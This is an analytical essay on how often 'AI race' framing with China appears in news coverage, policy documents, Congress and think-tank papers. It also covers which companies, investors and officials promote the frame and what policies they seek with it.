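Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles about AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it.

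They measured language about danger rather than races, but their results show that a count can grow much faster than a share. The share of articles with danger-related language rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, while the number of such articles rose more than sevenfold, from about 50 a month to about 377. Most of the added danger language concerned specific misuses, such as fraud, or vaguely described threats.

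If AI coverage grew sixfold, the number of articles with race framing probably grew too. For that number to stay the same, the share of AI articles with race framing would have to fall by more than 80 percent, for instance from 1.3 percent to 0.2 percent, and no study suggests a drop anywhere near that large.

Bárbara Mota's study of coverage of AI and politics makes such a fall look even less likely. She analyzed 6,829 articles published between 2010 and 2024 in twelve major newspapers, six in the Global North and six in the Global South. According to Freie Universität Berlin's *Neue Publikation* (2026), a summary of her article, coverage of AI and politics grew more than sixfold in the two years after ChatGPT's release, and the rivalry between China and the United States was one of its main themes. The newspapers often described that rivalry as a technological race.

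*Power, Emotion and AI*, a conference abstract covering the same number of articles from the same period, puts the rivalry's share at 11.4 percent. It was the third-largest theme, after the impact of social media (16.0 percent) and the digital economy (12.5 percent). Mota identified the themes through topic modeling, which uses software to group texts by words that tend to occur together. An article could fall under the rivalry theme without calling it a race, and a single figure for all fifteen years can't show whether the share changed. But the figure is more informative than CSET's in one respect, because it leaves out most of the product announcements and earnings reports.

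In Mota's account, rivalry with China was a large part of political coverage of AI, but other subjects drove the coverage's growth. She identifies 2018 as the first turning point and attributes it to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which drew attention to the use of algorithms to influence elections. Disinformation, elections and regulation drove the surge after ChatGPT.

*The Many Morals of AI* found that North American articles about AI had morals about competitiveness, progress or cooperation less often than articles from other regions, which might seem to contradict the idea that race framing is prominent in America. Piper and Pearman studied 8,924 articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by twelve English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They had two language models state each article's moral in a sentence and then reduce it to keywords.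 The North American articles more often had morals about skepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias.

Much of this contrast has little to do with AI, because the four North American newspapers were more negative in general. Their articles about AI had an estimated 33 percent chance of being negative, and their other articles 41 percent, both higher than in any other region. North American AI articles were 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman accounted for tone. They also cite a twelve-country comparison by Ittefaq and colleagues (2025) that also found North American coverage more negative. That result concerns tone, so it does not show whether competition is more prominent in one region than another.

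A story's moral also doesn't show whether it uses race language. An article could describe a race between American and Chinese companies, warn that the race will make them careless, and count as a story about caution. Piper and Pearman included "security" among their cautionary keywords, so an article urging the United States to keep its best chips away from China might also count as cautionary. They compared regions, not years, so their results don't show whether race framing has become more or less common in North America.

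### After DeepSeek

If race language in the news increased suddenly, it most likely did so after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The *Columbia Journalism Review* observed that much of the coverage described the release in geopolitical terms. The investor Marc Andreessen did the same in a post that called the model "AI's Sputnik moment". Imbrie and colleagues' search terms include "Sputnik", so a repeat of their count would have picked up every article that quoted that phrase. But the *Review* was giving its impression of the coverage, and nobody seems to have published such a count.

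*The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers the right months. It analyzes 20,581 news headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 and finds that coverage increased in October 2024 and January 2025, then gradually declined in the middle of 2025. Topic modeling produced five themes:

- AI's future and social change
- healthcare and business
- education, research and governance
- stocks and investment
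- market growth and forecasts

None of the themes is about China or a race. Race headlines may have been too rare to form their own theme, or the software may have grouped them with something else. The second explanation is plausible for headlines about DeepSeek, which shocked both Wall Street and Silicon Valley, according to DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026). A headline about falling technology shares could easily be grouped under stocks and investment even if the article was about losing to China.

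McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, a critique of anti-Chinese rhetoric, wrote that talk of an AI arms race between the United States and China had become increasingly prominent over the previous five years. This could be right even if the overall share of AI news that uses race framing stayed flat, because the claim is only about the US-China race. A regular reader would also see more of this talk if the share stayed the same while the number of articles multiplied.

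Researchers could answer much of this question with existing tools. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) used Media Cloud, a searchable archive of online news, to chart the share of American and Brazilian news that mentions AI. Researchers could chart race framing in a similar way using CSET's published search patterns, as long as they kept the same outlets throughout and counted countries and companies separately.

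## How common is race language in government, legislative and think-tank documents?

Race language is routine in Washington. The White House opens its AI plan with it, and members of both parties in Congress use it to argue for their bills. Chinese officials also write about AI competition, mostly economic competition, but the plans they have addressed to other countries since 2025 stress cooperation. Hardly anyone has counted how often policy documents use race language or whether its use has grown. Researchers usually read the documents closely and describe their themes, which shows what governments mean by a race but not how common the language is.

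### Strategy papers from three powers

Schmid and colleagues analyzed 34 strategy papers from the United States, China and the EU to see whether "arms race" fits what governments describe. The papers they cite date from 2017 to 2021. They compared the metaphor with the texts on four points:

| | In an arms race | In the strategy papers |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | One side wins what the other loses | Governments waver between that view and mutual gain |
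| Participants | States acting as single units | Networks of ministries, companies and researchers that governments try to steer |
| Motives | Security | Security mixed with growth and status |
| AI itself | A weapon | Mostly a key technology for the economy and society, occasionally a weapon, such as the "killer bees" in one Chinese text |

They instead describe an "innovation race" in which networks of companies, states and research institutes compete for technological supremacy while also cooperating. The three powers emphasize different things. The American papers treat success as an advantage over others, while the EU, with some exceptions, treats cooperation as what makes fair competition possible.

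The table covers what the papers mean, not the words they use. A government could use the word "race" throughout a strategy about growth and universities. Public strategies also probably understate military aims, especially when education and industry ministries write them.

*Narratives of "Tech Wars"* (Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann, 2023) uses a more explicit coding scheme. It treats a government's documents as a story with a setting, protagonists and a plot. Coders mark whether the setting is confrontational, competitive or cooperative, how the text describes other powers, what the government wants from AI, and how it plans to get it. The researchers read several documents together to settle these categories, then began with 15 Chinese policy documents.

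The documents contained all three settings, but most of the competition they described was over markets, patents, standards and brands. The documents almost never named the United States or the EU, so the coders had to infer them from phrases such as "major developed countries". A search for country names, like the one Nguyen and Hekman ran on newspapers, would miss most of this rivalry.

The tone of Chinese documents also depended on their intended audience. According to Lambach and colleagues, a 2018 white paper on technical standards describes China as striving for "dominance in a new round of international competition", and other domestic documents stated the goal of making the country a "manufacturing superpower" and a "cyber superpower". In 2021 the foreign ministry, writing for other governments, opposed "exclusive groups" and asked countries to "refrain from seeking absolute military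 advantage". A researcher who sampled only one kind of document could make China look much more or much less competitive than it is.

The pilot study called the "AI Arms Race" a misnomer and reported an impression that official language about AI was becoming more down-to-earth. The full study, *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026), reconstructed the narratives of all three powers and found support for expectations of an intensifying race between the United States and China. The EU appeared more as a bystander that hopes to lead on norms and standards. The two studies may differ because governments became more combative in the three years between them, or because American documents were always more combative than the Chinese ones in the pilot. Only a year-by-year comparison of the same kinds of document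 could separate these explanations.

These studies are also not fully independent, because Lambach co-authored PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, the journal article that Schmid and colleagues summarize.

*Talking AI into Being* (Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, 2022) compared the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. It found very similar stories in all four: AI is inevitable and will upend society, other countries are competing for it, and so national leaders must act. The governments' visions of the future differed much more. If appeals to international competition are a convention of national AI strategies, finding one in a particular strategy is weak evidence of how worried that government is.

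### International organizations

Cambridge University's AI & Geopolitics Project (AIxGEO) has by far the largest collection of policy documents. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) describes 1,041 of them, spanning a decade, from bodies that include the UN, the OECD, the World Trade Organization, NATO, the African Union and the G20. The researchers found similar priorities almost everywhere, including accountability for algorithms, data protection, help for workers and cooperation on security. They had expected the contest between the United States and China to have split these bodies into camps. The bodies did differ in their methods. On transparency, for instance, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI affects a decision about them, while members of the Pacific group APEC rely on human officials to keep the final say.

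Turobov's findings are good evidence that governments can agree on goals while their rivalry continues, but weak evidence that they seldom use race language, because Turobov reports no measure of competitive or zero-sum wording. An organization could list data protection as a priority and call AI a race in the same document. Turobov notes that NATO acknowledges "fierce competition" while setting up a board to apply ethical principles to AI.

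The choice of organizations also affects how much race language appears. The United States and China both belong to the UN, the WTO, APEC and the G20, and neither is likely to approve a text that describes it as a rival to beat. China does not belong to NATO, which may be why the most competitive phrase in the essay comes from NATO.

An earlier stage of the project shows how much one organization can weigh in the total. Turobov, Coyle and Harding, in *Moving beyond competition*, used ChatGPT, with manual review, to find themes in 714 documents from 2016 to March 2024:

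| Organization | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | 363 | 51% |
| NATO | 145 | 20% |
| WTO | 143 | 20% |
| UN | 63 | 9% |

Half of the documents came from the OECD, which mainly gives economic policy advice. The project also has a position on the subject. Its host, the Bennett School of Public Policy, presents a collection of the project's essays challenging the idea that AI is a zero-sum race in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026). The findings may still be right, but this is a reason to want an independent check. Anyone could do one by running CSET's search patterns on the team's published dataset of 714 documents.

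### The American and Chinese plans of 2025

China published an AI plan three days after the White House released its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls AI an "international public good" and asks for "global solidarity". The English version does not contain the words "race", "competition" or "dominance". The nearest thing to a complaint about a rival is a call to "reduce and remove technology barriers", which readers could take as a reference to American export controls.

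Commentators often compare these two documents, although the American plan contains instructions for federal agencies and the Chinese one was addressed to foreign governments at an international conference. A closer match for the American plan is the Chinese State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), published on August 26, which sets out how ministries and provinces should spread AI through the economy.

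| | US AI Action Plan | China's global plan | China's AI+ plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released in 2025 | July 23 | July 26 | August 26 |
| Main readers | US federal agencies | Other governments | Chinese ministries and provinces |
| Stated aim | "Global dominance" in AI | Development and safety through cooperation | An "intelligent economy and intelligent society" |
| Rivalry | A race that America must win | None by name | Little, and none of it military |

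The wording differs sharply even in this fairer comparison. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* counted the phrase "national security" 24 times in the American plan and once in the AI+ plan. The count does not adjust for length, but the American plan would have to be 24 times as long to explain the gap. ChinaTalk also found no mention of defense or the military in the Chinese plan, and thought the plan's writers measured China against its own goals rather than against other countries. The plan's adoption targets, for example, are for 70 percent of the country to use AI-powered devices and agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

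Translation complicates any such count. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the results of an English search for either word depend on which one the translator chose. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which maps the links between terms in American, European and Chinese AI policy texts, found that *anquan* was the only term in the Chinese network that connected technical words such as "model" and "data" with words about society and governance. In the Chinese texts it also largely meant keeping social order.

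The same word appears in a remark by Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who helped draft the AI+ plan. According to ChinaTalk, Zhou described a consensus among the drafters that "a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk". The phrase could equally mean the greatest source of insecurity. Either way, Chinese officials had a reason to put speed ahead of caution without any reference to America.

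Just Security, an online law and policy journal, contrasts Washington's language of dominance with Beijing's support for multilateralism, but argues that the two strategies are converging. Both governments now want to speed up adoption at home, support AI exports and open-source models, and manage risks without constraining development. If that is right, race language cannot be necessary for such policies, since Beijing has arrived at similar ones with the opposite rhetoric, though it may still help win support for them in Washington.

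Chinese officials may still think in terms of a race. The State Council's 2017 plan and the other documents in the 2023 pilot study contain plenty of competitive language. Beijing may have dropped the theme from its main public plans because its views changed, or because cooperation appeals more to the countries it wants to win over. Davutoğlu, in *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, favors the second explanation and places both July plans in "a new kind of arms race" for legitimacy. That description is Davutoğlu's, so a researcher coding the Chinese text should not count it.

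According to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), several Chinese ministries and agencies issued an action plan in July 2026 that again promises international cooperation and help for countries that lag behind in AI.

### Congress

No one appears to have published a count of the phrase "AI race" in the *Congressional Record* or in hearing transcripts. The evidence consists of one close reading, one count of a related subject, and the impressions of people who work in Congress.

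Some people involved in congressional debates about AI think the phrase is everywhere. In June 2025, a witness told a House committee on competition with China that its members were "likely numb" to the headlines, reports and memos about America's AI race (Beall, 2025). Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*, from April 2026, quotes Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, who called the line "commonplace" and worried that members kept repeating it without a strategy. If he is right, further increases in the count would be weaker and weaker evidence of what anyone believes.

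The theme appeared as early as the fall of 2016, when Senator Ted Cruz warned a hearing about "ceding leadership" in AI to China and Russia, according to Roll Call. China published its national AI plan the following year.

By 2026, members of Congress were using race language to support very different positions. Republicans cited the race in support of coal power, faster permits and a bill to let the president waive some environmental rules for mineral refineries. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the Trump administration of "ceding our advantages in the AI race" by letting companies sell some chips to China. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, used "winning the AI arms race" to support a bill requiring certain exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. A study that only counted race language would miss these differences.

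In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) closely analyzed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She coded passages of one to six lines and identified three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American AI serves American values and interests. She calls the third idea "AI nationalism".

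Some of her examples are clearly race framing. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia asked senators to weigh security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, contrasted AI that would reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party with AI that would strengthen open markets and democracy. His example describes a rivalry over values more than speed.

But Leach's AI nationalism theme includes some material that isn't race framing and omits some that is. It includes a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that new laws should not stop innovation by small companies and researchers, although the passage mentions no other country. Senator Richard Blumenthal's comparison of AI to a gold rush, with everybody "trying to get to the gold", plainly describes a commercial race, but Leach places it under inevitability. She does not count the passages in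 each theme, and six hearings before one subcommittee cannot represent Congress. Her study does show that competition with China was a familiar argument even in hearings about oversight, under a Democratic chairman, before the second Trump administration.

The nearest measure of race language in bills is a count of those that refer to China, from *A Congress Approaching Midterms that Reacts to Turbulent U.S.-China Relations* (Zhang, 2026), written for the Institute for China-America Studies. Members of Congress introduced 5,354 bills and resolutions between August and December 2025, and 365 of them (6.8 percent) referred to China, a higher share than in the first seven months of the year. Republicans sponsored 337 of the 365 and Democrats 28.

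Those bills cover subjects as varied as Taiwan, medicines and the trade in donkey products, so the number about AI must be much smaller. At most about 7 percent of the measures from those months can have mentioned an AI race with China, since any bill that did so also mentioned China. The twelve-to-one split between the parties doesn't necessarily contradict Roll Call's picture of a slogan that both share. Zhang attributes the split partly to Republican control of both chambers and partly to Democrats' concentration on domestic issues. Speaking about a race also takes a member much less effort than drafting a bill about one.

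Researchers have what they need for a proper count. *CoCoHD* (2024) is a dataset of congressional hearings that its creators designed for tracking topics across committees, parties and years. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) offers a suitable method, although its subject is AI and work. Its authors identified 19,411 speeches in 33 parliaments as being about AI, 5,317 of which also discussed work, and they kept three measures apart:

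- speeches about AI as a share of all substantive speeches
- speeches about AI and work as a share of all substantive speeches
- speeches about AI and work as a share of speeches about AI (27 percent overall)

Applied to "race" instead of "work", these measures would distinguish growth in race language from growth in talk about AI, as counts and shares do for news coverage.

### Think tanks

Nobody appears to have systematically measured race language in think-tank papers either. CSET's counts for *Foreign Affairs* and *Defense One* come closest, because policy specialists write for both, but those are magazines and the counts stop in 2019.

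Later papers often build on the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The report is strictly a government document, and Schmid and colleagues use it as one, citing it for the belief that whoever moves first in AI gains an advantage. The report's second half is titled "Winning the Technology Competition". A search for "race" alone would miss that title, although it expresses the same idea.

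Recent think-tank papers use the language for all three purposes that CSET distinguished in its early study of the specialist press. The R Street Institute, which favors free markets, made the race a reason to support a policy when it titled its response to the Action Plan *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, mainly describes the current state of the competition, which it calls a "battle for AI superiority". The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* objects to the whole concept, tracing it to "winner-takes-all capitalism" and arguing that it is a poor fit for a technology that needs collaboration.

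Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) is harder to classify, because its full title includes "the global AI race" but it questions whether the race has only two serious contestants. These examples show that think tanks disagree about the race, but they are too few to show which view is most common.

Counting words would also miss the imagery that comes with them. In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney argues that talk of an AI arms race revives the "Yellow Peril", an old racist image of Asian peoples as a menace to the West. She connects it with the "clash of civilizations", in which the opponents are whole cultures and not just governments. Her argument is interpretive and does not show how common such imagery is in policy texts. It does suggest that coders could record whether a writer attributes hostile aims to the Chinese government, the Communist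 Party or "the Chinese".

American politicians describe the Chinese rival in several ways. The House Foreign Affairs Committee named a hearing "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party", which identifies a political party as the opponent. At a 2023 Senate hearing, Coons said that "the Chinese are insisting" on AI that serves the party, which does not distinguish the people from their rulers. In June 2026, Mast cast America as a superhero and China as a supervillain, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), a news story on Senator Jim Banks's official website. Mast's contrast does not mention ethnicity, so a coder would need a separate category for it, but it makes it about as hard as ethnic language does to see China as a rival with ordinary interests and fears.

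## Who promotes the race frame, and what do they ask for?

AI companies, investors, defense contractors, think tanks and politicians of both parties promote the race frame, but they ask for different things. Companies often cite the race with China when they ask for lighter regulation, public money or faster building permits. Some also cite it when they ask for restrictions, occasionally on themselves.

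The largest body of evidence comes from the 10,068 comments that the White House's science office received on what the AI Action Plan should contain. It invited the comments in February 2025 and published them that April.

### Ten thousand comments on the Action Plan

*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) used a large language model to sort these comments by type of author and by "worldview". "Accelerationists" want speed and few rules, and "national security hawks" see AI as a strategic asset in a global contest. The other four emphasize fairness and accountability, open-source AI, catastrophic risk, and civil liberties and public welfare. The model gave most comments a main and a secondary worldview, and discarded 485 as unserious, off-topic or vague. The researchers also read 45 comments closely.

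| Group | Comments kept | Share | Main positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Big Tech" | 16 | 0.2% | Nearly all want American leadership. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon lean accelerationist; Microsoft and IBM stress trust and voluntary standards |
| "Small Tech", including venture capital firms | 249 | 2.6% | Mixed, with venture capital firms the most opposed to regulation |
| "Civil society", including individuals | 9,318 | 97.2% | Accountability, civil liberties and copyright |

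The positions in the last column rest heavily on the close reading, which is fortunate because the model's labels have two weaknesses.

The first concerns the accuracy of the worldview labels. Before labeling the full set, Carvão and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Flash and found that the two models agreed on about 85 percent of worldviews. But both models can give the same wrong label. If they agreed on 85 of 100 comments and 20 of those shared labels were wrong, neither model could be right about more than 80 comments. The researchers corrected a few mistakes by hand but report no test of the worldview labels against human ones. They also seem to have revised the prompt after comparing the models, so the 85 percent may not apply to the version they used.

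The prompt is a bigger problem for studying race framing. It listed typical phrases for each worldview, and "compete with China" was on the accelerationist list. If accelerationists are then found to talk about competing with China, that is partly because the researchers defined them that way. The researchers also told the model to attribute comments about a global AI race to national security hawks. The same sentence could therefore count toward either worldview, and neither label measures how much race language a group uses. The prompt did tell the model not to rely on key phrases alone, but the researchers do not show how well it followed that instruction. Carvão, Adler and colleagues themselves warned in a later paper, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), that commercial models' assessments of AI policy vary with the prompt and the model, and that the value judgments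 behind them are rarely visible.

"Civil society" is also a misleading name for the third group. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis of the same comments by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), found that individuals had sent 9,313 of them. About 95 percent of the individual comments concerned copyright, and more than 90 percent were very short, negative and without substance. Organizations can therefore account for only about one in twenty of the "civil society" comments, and they include trade associations and companies such as JPMorgan Chase. Any average for the group mostly reflects the views of people who were angry about AI companies' use of creative work.

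*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) studied the same consultation with topic modeling, which does not require researchers to define worldviews in advance. It found a similar divide between individuals, who worried about what AI would do to people's lives, and other groups, who were more concerned with its development. The wording of the Harvard prompt therefore probably did not cause the divide. However, a letter about "AI development" does not necessarily describe a race.

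Karakanta and colleagues also concluded that the Action Plan mostly reflects the private sector's concerns. This does not show that companies persuaded the White House, which may already have agreed with them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, analyzed 755 comments from organizations and found that the plan went further than the commenters had on export controls and the military's role in AI. The plan also left out copyright, on which OpenAI had asked for help.

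The consultation encouraged race language. According to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the official page for the comments, the plan was meant to set out what would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". Even a company that cared little about China therefore had a good reason to mention it. This makes the comments better evidence of how organizations argue to this administration than of what they believe.

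### Messages and requests

A Transformer investigation published in May 2026 follows the race message through advertisements, testimony and lobbying campaigns. The table below combines its findings with those from the consultation. "Pre-emption" means a national law or policy that overrides or blocks state laws.

| Promoter | Message about the race | Request |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | American-led AI must prevail over AI built by the Chinese Communist Party | Data centers, more government use of AI, freedom to train on copyrighted work, pre-emption |
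| Anthropic | China could overtake America if it builds powerful AI first | Tighter chip export controls, mandatory tests for national security risks, more electricity |
| Meta | Open-source AI is the foundation of American leadership | No export controls on open models, pre-emption |
| Nvidia, a chipmaker | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Fewer export controls on chips |
| Scale AI and Palantir, military suppliers | America must win an "AI War" (Scale AI) and "dominate" (Palantir) | More Pentagon spending on AI |
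| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | Chinese dominance is the greatest risk from AI | Few legal duties for developers, pre-emption |
| American Edge Project, an advocacy group | A patchwork of state laws would let China "surge ahead" | No such patchwork |
| Leading the Future, a political fund | Some AI policies would help China gain superiority | Votes for candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" |

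Transformer discloses connections to several of the organizations it describes. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also funded CSET and the think tank RAND, two of the groups that the article says shaped Biden officials' thinking about the race. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. The article also draws on a forthcoming paper co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the two Cambridge researchers who warned about race rhetoric in 2018, so the article is not independent support for that warning.

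OpenAI's comment on the Action Plan is the clearest case of one argument being used to support many requests. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China and found that OpenAI invoked the country in every proposal. American authors and AI companies, for example, would be arguing over payment for training data even if China had no AI industry, but OpenAI presented the dispute as part of a contest for world leadership. According to Just Security, it called its right to use the data a "matter of national security" because Chinese competitors can use copyrighted material freely.

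The GenAI Collective (2025), a much smaller commenter, asked the government to treat data as a strategic asset so that America could be sure of "dominance over China in the AI arms race". It based the recommendation on a survey and interviews in its own network, where people named access to data as the greatest bottleneck. The group cited the race as a reason for the government to meet a need that came from developers' work.

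Defense contractors are more directly involved because they sell to the military. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the president that America must win. He had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale AI won a $249 million contract in 2022. The company therefore stood to gain from Wang's advice, but these figures don't show that his advice led to the funding or the contract.

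Some investors have used the same message against safety rules. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a state bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. It warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

Counting promoters can make support for a message look broader than it is. Meta made its case in a comment and also funds American Edge, which ran advertisements about the race on Facebook and television. Andreessen Horowitz wrote a comment, paid for the California website and, with OpenAI's Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a fund that has raised more than $100 million. A researcher who counted each of these separately would find five promoters, although Meta and Andreessen Horowitz funded or helped create the other three.

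Overall lobbying budgets are less informative about how much companies spend promoting a race, because companies also lobby on taxes, trade and much else. Eight of the largest technology companies had spent $36 million on lobbying in 2025 by the time the Action Plan came out, according to figures from the campaign group Issue One that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduced. Meta spent the most, $13.8 million, and Nvidia's spending was almost five times its level a year earlier.

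The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, compiled a timeline of race rhetoric and found it well beyond AI safety, in debates over antitrust, data privacy and industrial policy. AI Now argues that the race frame grew from an occasional talking point into an established position shared by government, the military and the industry. In an early example from 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. He was testifying about Facebook's Cambridge Analytica data scandal.

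### Opposite requests from the same race

Anthropic and Nvidia both say America should win the AI race, but disagree about whether China should be able to buy advanced American chips. Anthropic wants stricter export controls, including agreements with other governments to stop smuggling. Nvidia calls the controls "misguided".

Their disagreement is largely about a factual question, whether export controls slow Chinese developers more than they encourage China to build its own chip industry. If they do, a country trying to stay ahead should restrict chip exports, but otherwise it loses sales and influence and gets little in return. The Center for Data Innovation (2025), a think tank that asked the administration to put rapid adoption of AI first, took a position close to Nvidia's. According to Just Security, it said that the controls hurt American companies without meaningfully slowing China.

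Nvidia's view was probably in the minority among organizations that answered the consultation. IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations from 721 organizations' comments. Only 194 concerned export controls, and most of those were for stronger or more effective controls. IFP counted recommendations rather than organizations, so one think tank with a long list could outweigh several companies.

Groups also split over open models, which anyone can download and modify. Meta argued that restricting their export would help China. Anthropic asked for export restrictions on certain models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, supported openness and warned that restrictions would hand leadership to "foreign adversaries". Even groups that want stronger safeguards on government use of AI sometimes use the race as an argument.

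Anthropic also used national security to argue for a safety rule. It proposed requiring developers, itself included, to test their systems if evidence shows that these pose critical national security risks. It wanted the government to keep its AI Safety Institute, and warned that the theft of a single frontier model could undermine the export controls. Race framing can therefore also support stronger precautions, but it favors some kinds over others. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons fits a story about foreign enemies much better than auditing it for racial bias in lending.

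### Officials, think tanks and their funders

Some officials came to government from organizations that already promoted the race frame. A *WIRED* report cited by Transformer traced the Biden administration's chip controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked for the National Security Commission on AI, whose 2021 report called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending. The commission's chairman, Eric Schmidt, later backed the Special Competitive Studies Project, another group that appears to have influenced Biden officials.

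The second Trump administration drew its AI advisers from a different circle. David Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta and Amazon. Sriram Krishnan, another White House AI adviser, had been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the science office, had been a managing director at Scale AI. These careers may explain why each administration found particular versions of the race convincing. Presidents may also have chosen advisers who already shared their views.

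Officials also promote the frame to the public. In July 2025 Trump called America "the country that started the AI race", according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025), which described the competition as having no clear prize or finish line.

CSET produced the longest counts of race framing in the news but also takes part in the policy debate, which complicates the evidence on how common the framing is. In its comment on the Action Plan, it argued that America should stay at the frontier of open models, partly to compete with China. Nothing suggests that this involvement distorted its counts, which others can check. But most organizations that study race framing have a stake in how governments respond to it.

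### The case for racing

Promoters have a serious argument, and it does not depend on anyone's profits. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. Someone will build extremely powerful AI whether or not the United States does.
2. Whoever builds it first could gain a large and lasting military and economic advantage.
3. The most likely rival is China, an authoritarian state.
4. American restraint would not make China hold back.

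If all four are true, slowing down could give an authoritarian government power over everyone else, a risk that safety advocates may overlook. Fortune (2025) reported that accelerationists reason this way about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They add that faster progress would bring economic growth and scientific breakthroughs, so excessive caution also does harm.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, started from similar premises but proposed a different plan in a 2024 essay. A coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly while restricting rivals' access to chips. It would then offer a share of AI's economic benefits to authoritarian states that became liberal democracies. States that refused would face the coalition's superior, AI-enhanced military.

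A more modest version of the case does not require superintelligence. CSET, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the think tank CNAS worried that developing countries would adopt Chinese open models with "authoritarian values" built in, according to Just Security. The Center for Data Innovation said DeepSeek's open models were already a preferred choice for many African developers. For these groups, being second matters because other countries will depend on the leader's technology, even if neither side gains a decisive advantage.

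Critics dispute the premises, above all the claim that China is pursuing the same goal. But even if the premises are true, most of the policy questions remain open. The premises support staying ahead of China, which a government can do by speeding up its own companies, slowing Chinese ones or preventing theft. It could also give up part of a large lead to allow more time for testing. Someone who argues for repealing a rule because "we must win" needs evidence that the rule would cause enough delay to matter.

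### Self-interest or belief?

Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that in Washington, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If lobbyists see it that way, they will invoke a race with China whether or not they believe in one. Transformer accepts that some promoters are sincere. Sincerity and self-interest can also coexist, since an executive may come to believe in a race partly because the belief suits the company.

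Nvidia sells chips, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that need them, so each would gain from the policy it supports. But both would probably ask for the same things if they fully believed what they say, so a match between a company's request and its interests is weak evidence of insincerity. Several other kinds of evidence would help more.

A company that asks for rules it would rather avoid is more likely to mean what it says about the danger. Anthropic's support for mandatory testing is an example, although large developers can usually bear the cost of a rule more easily than small ones. Most companies' requests are not of this kind. IFP found that frontier developers as a group concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and avoided evidence of risks.

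What people say when they aren't asking for anything also helps show whether they believe the race frame. According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. *Axios* reporters wrote in January 2025 that all their background conversations with Biden's senior officials came back to China. Those officials were about to leave office and had less to gain from exaggerating, though they may have wanted to defend their record. Companies' internal planning documents would be better evidence than either, since a company that fears losing to China should prepare for it in private.

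The order of events can also help in judging motives. Zuckerberg warned about Chinese competition when senators were questioning how his company should be regulated, two years after he had tried to win over the Chinese government with a publicized jog around Tiananmen Square. He may have changed his mind, but the timing is suspicious. Matheny had studied risks to human survival at Oxford before he worked on policy toward China, which makes a commercial motive less plausible. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published a long essay in 2024 calling for a trillion-dollar effort to beat China, then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. His motive is harder to judge, because he could have written the essay to promote investments he already planned or made the investments because he believed what he wrote.

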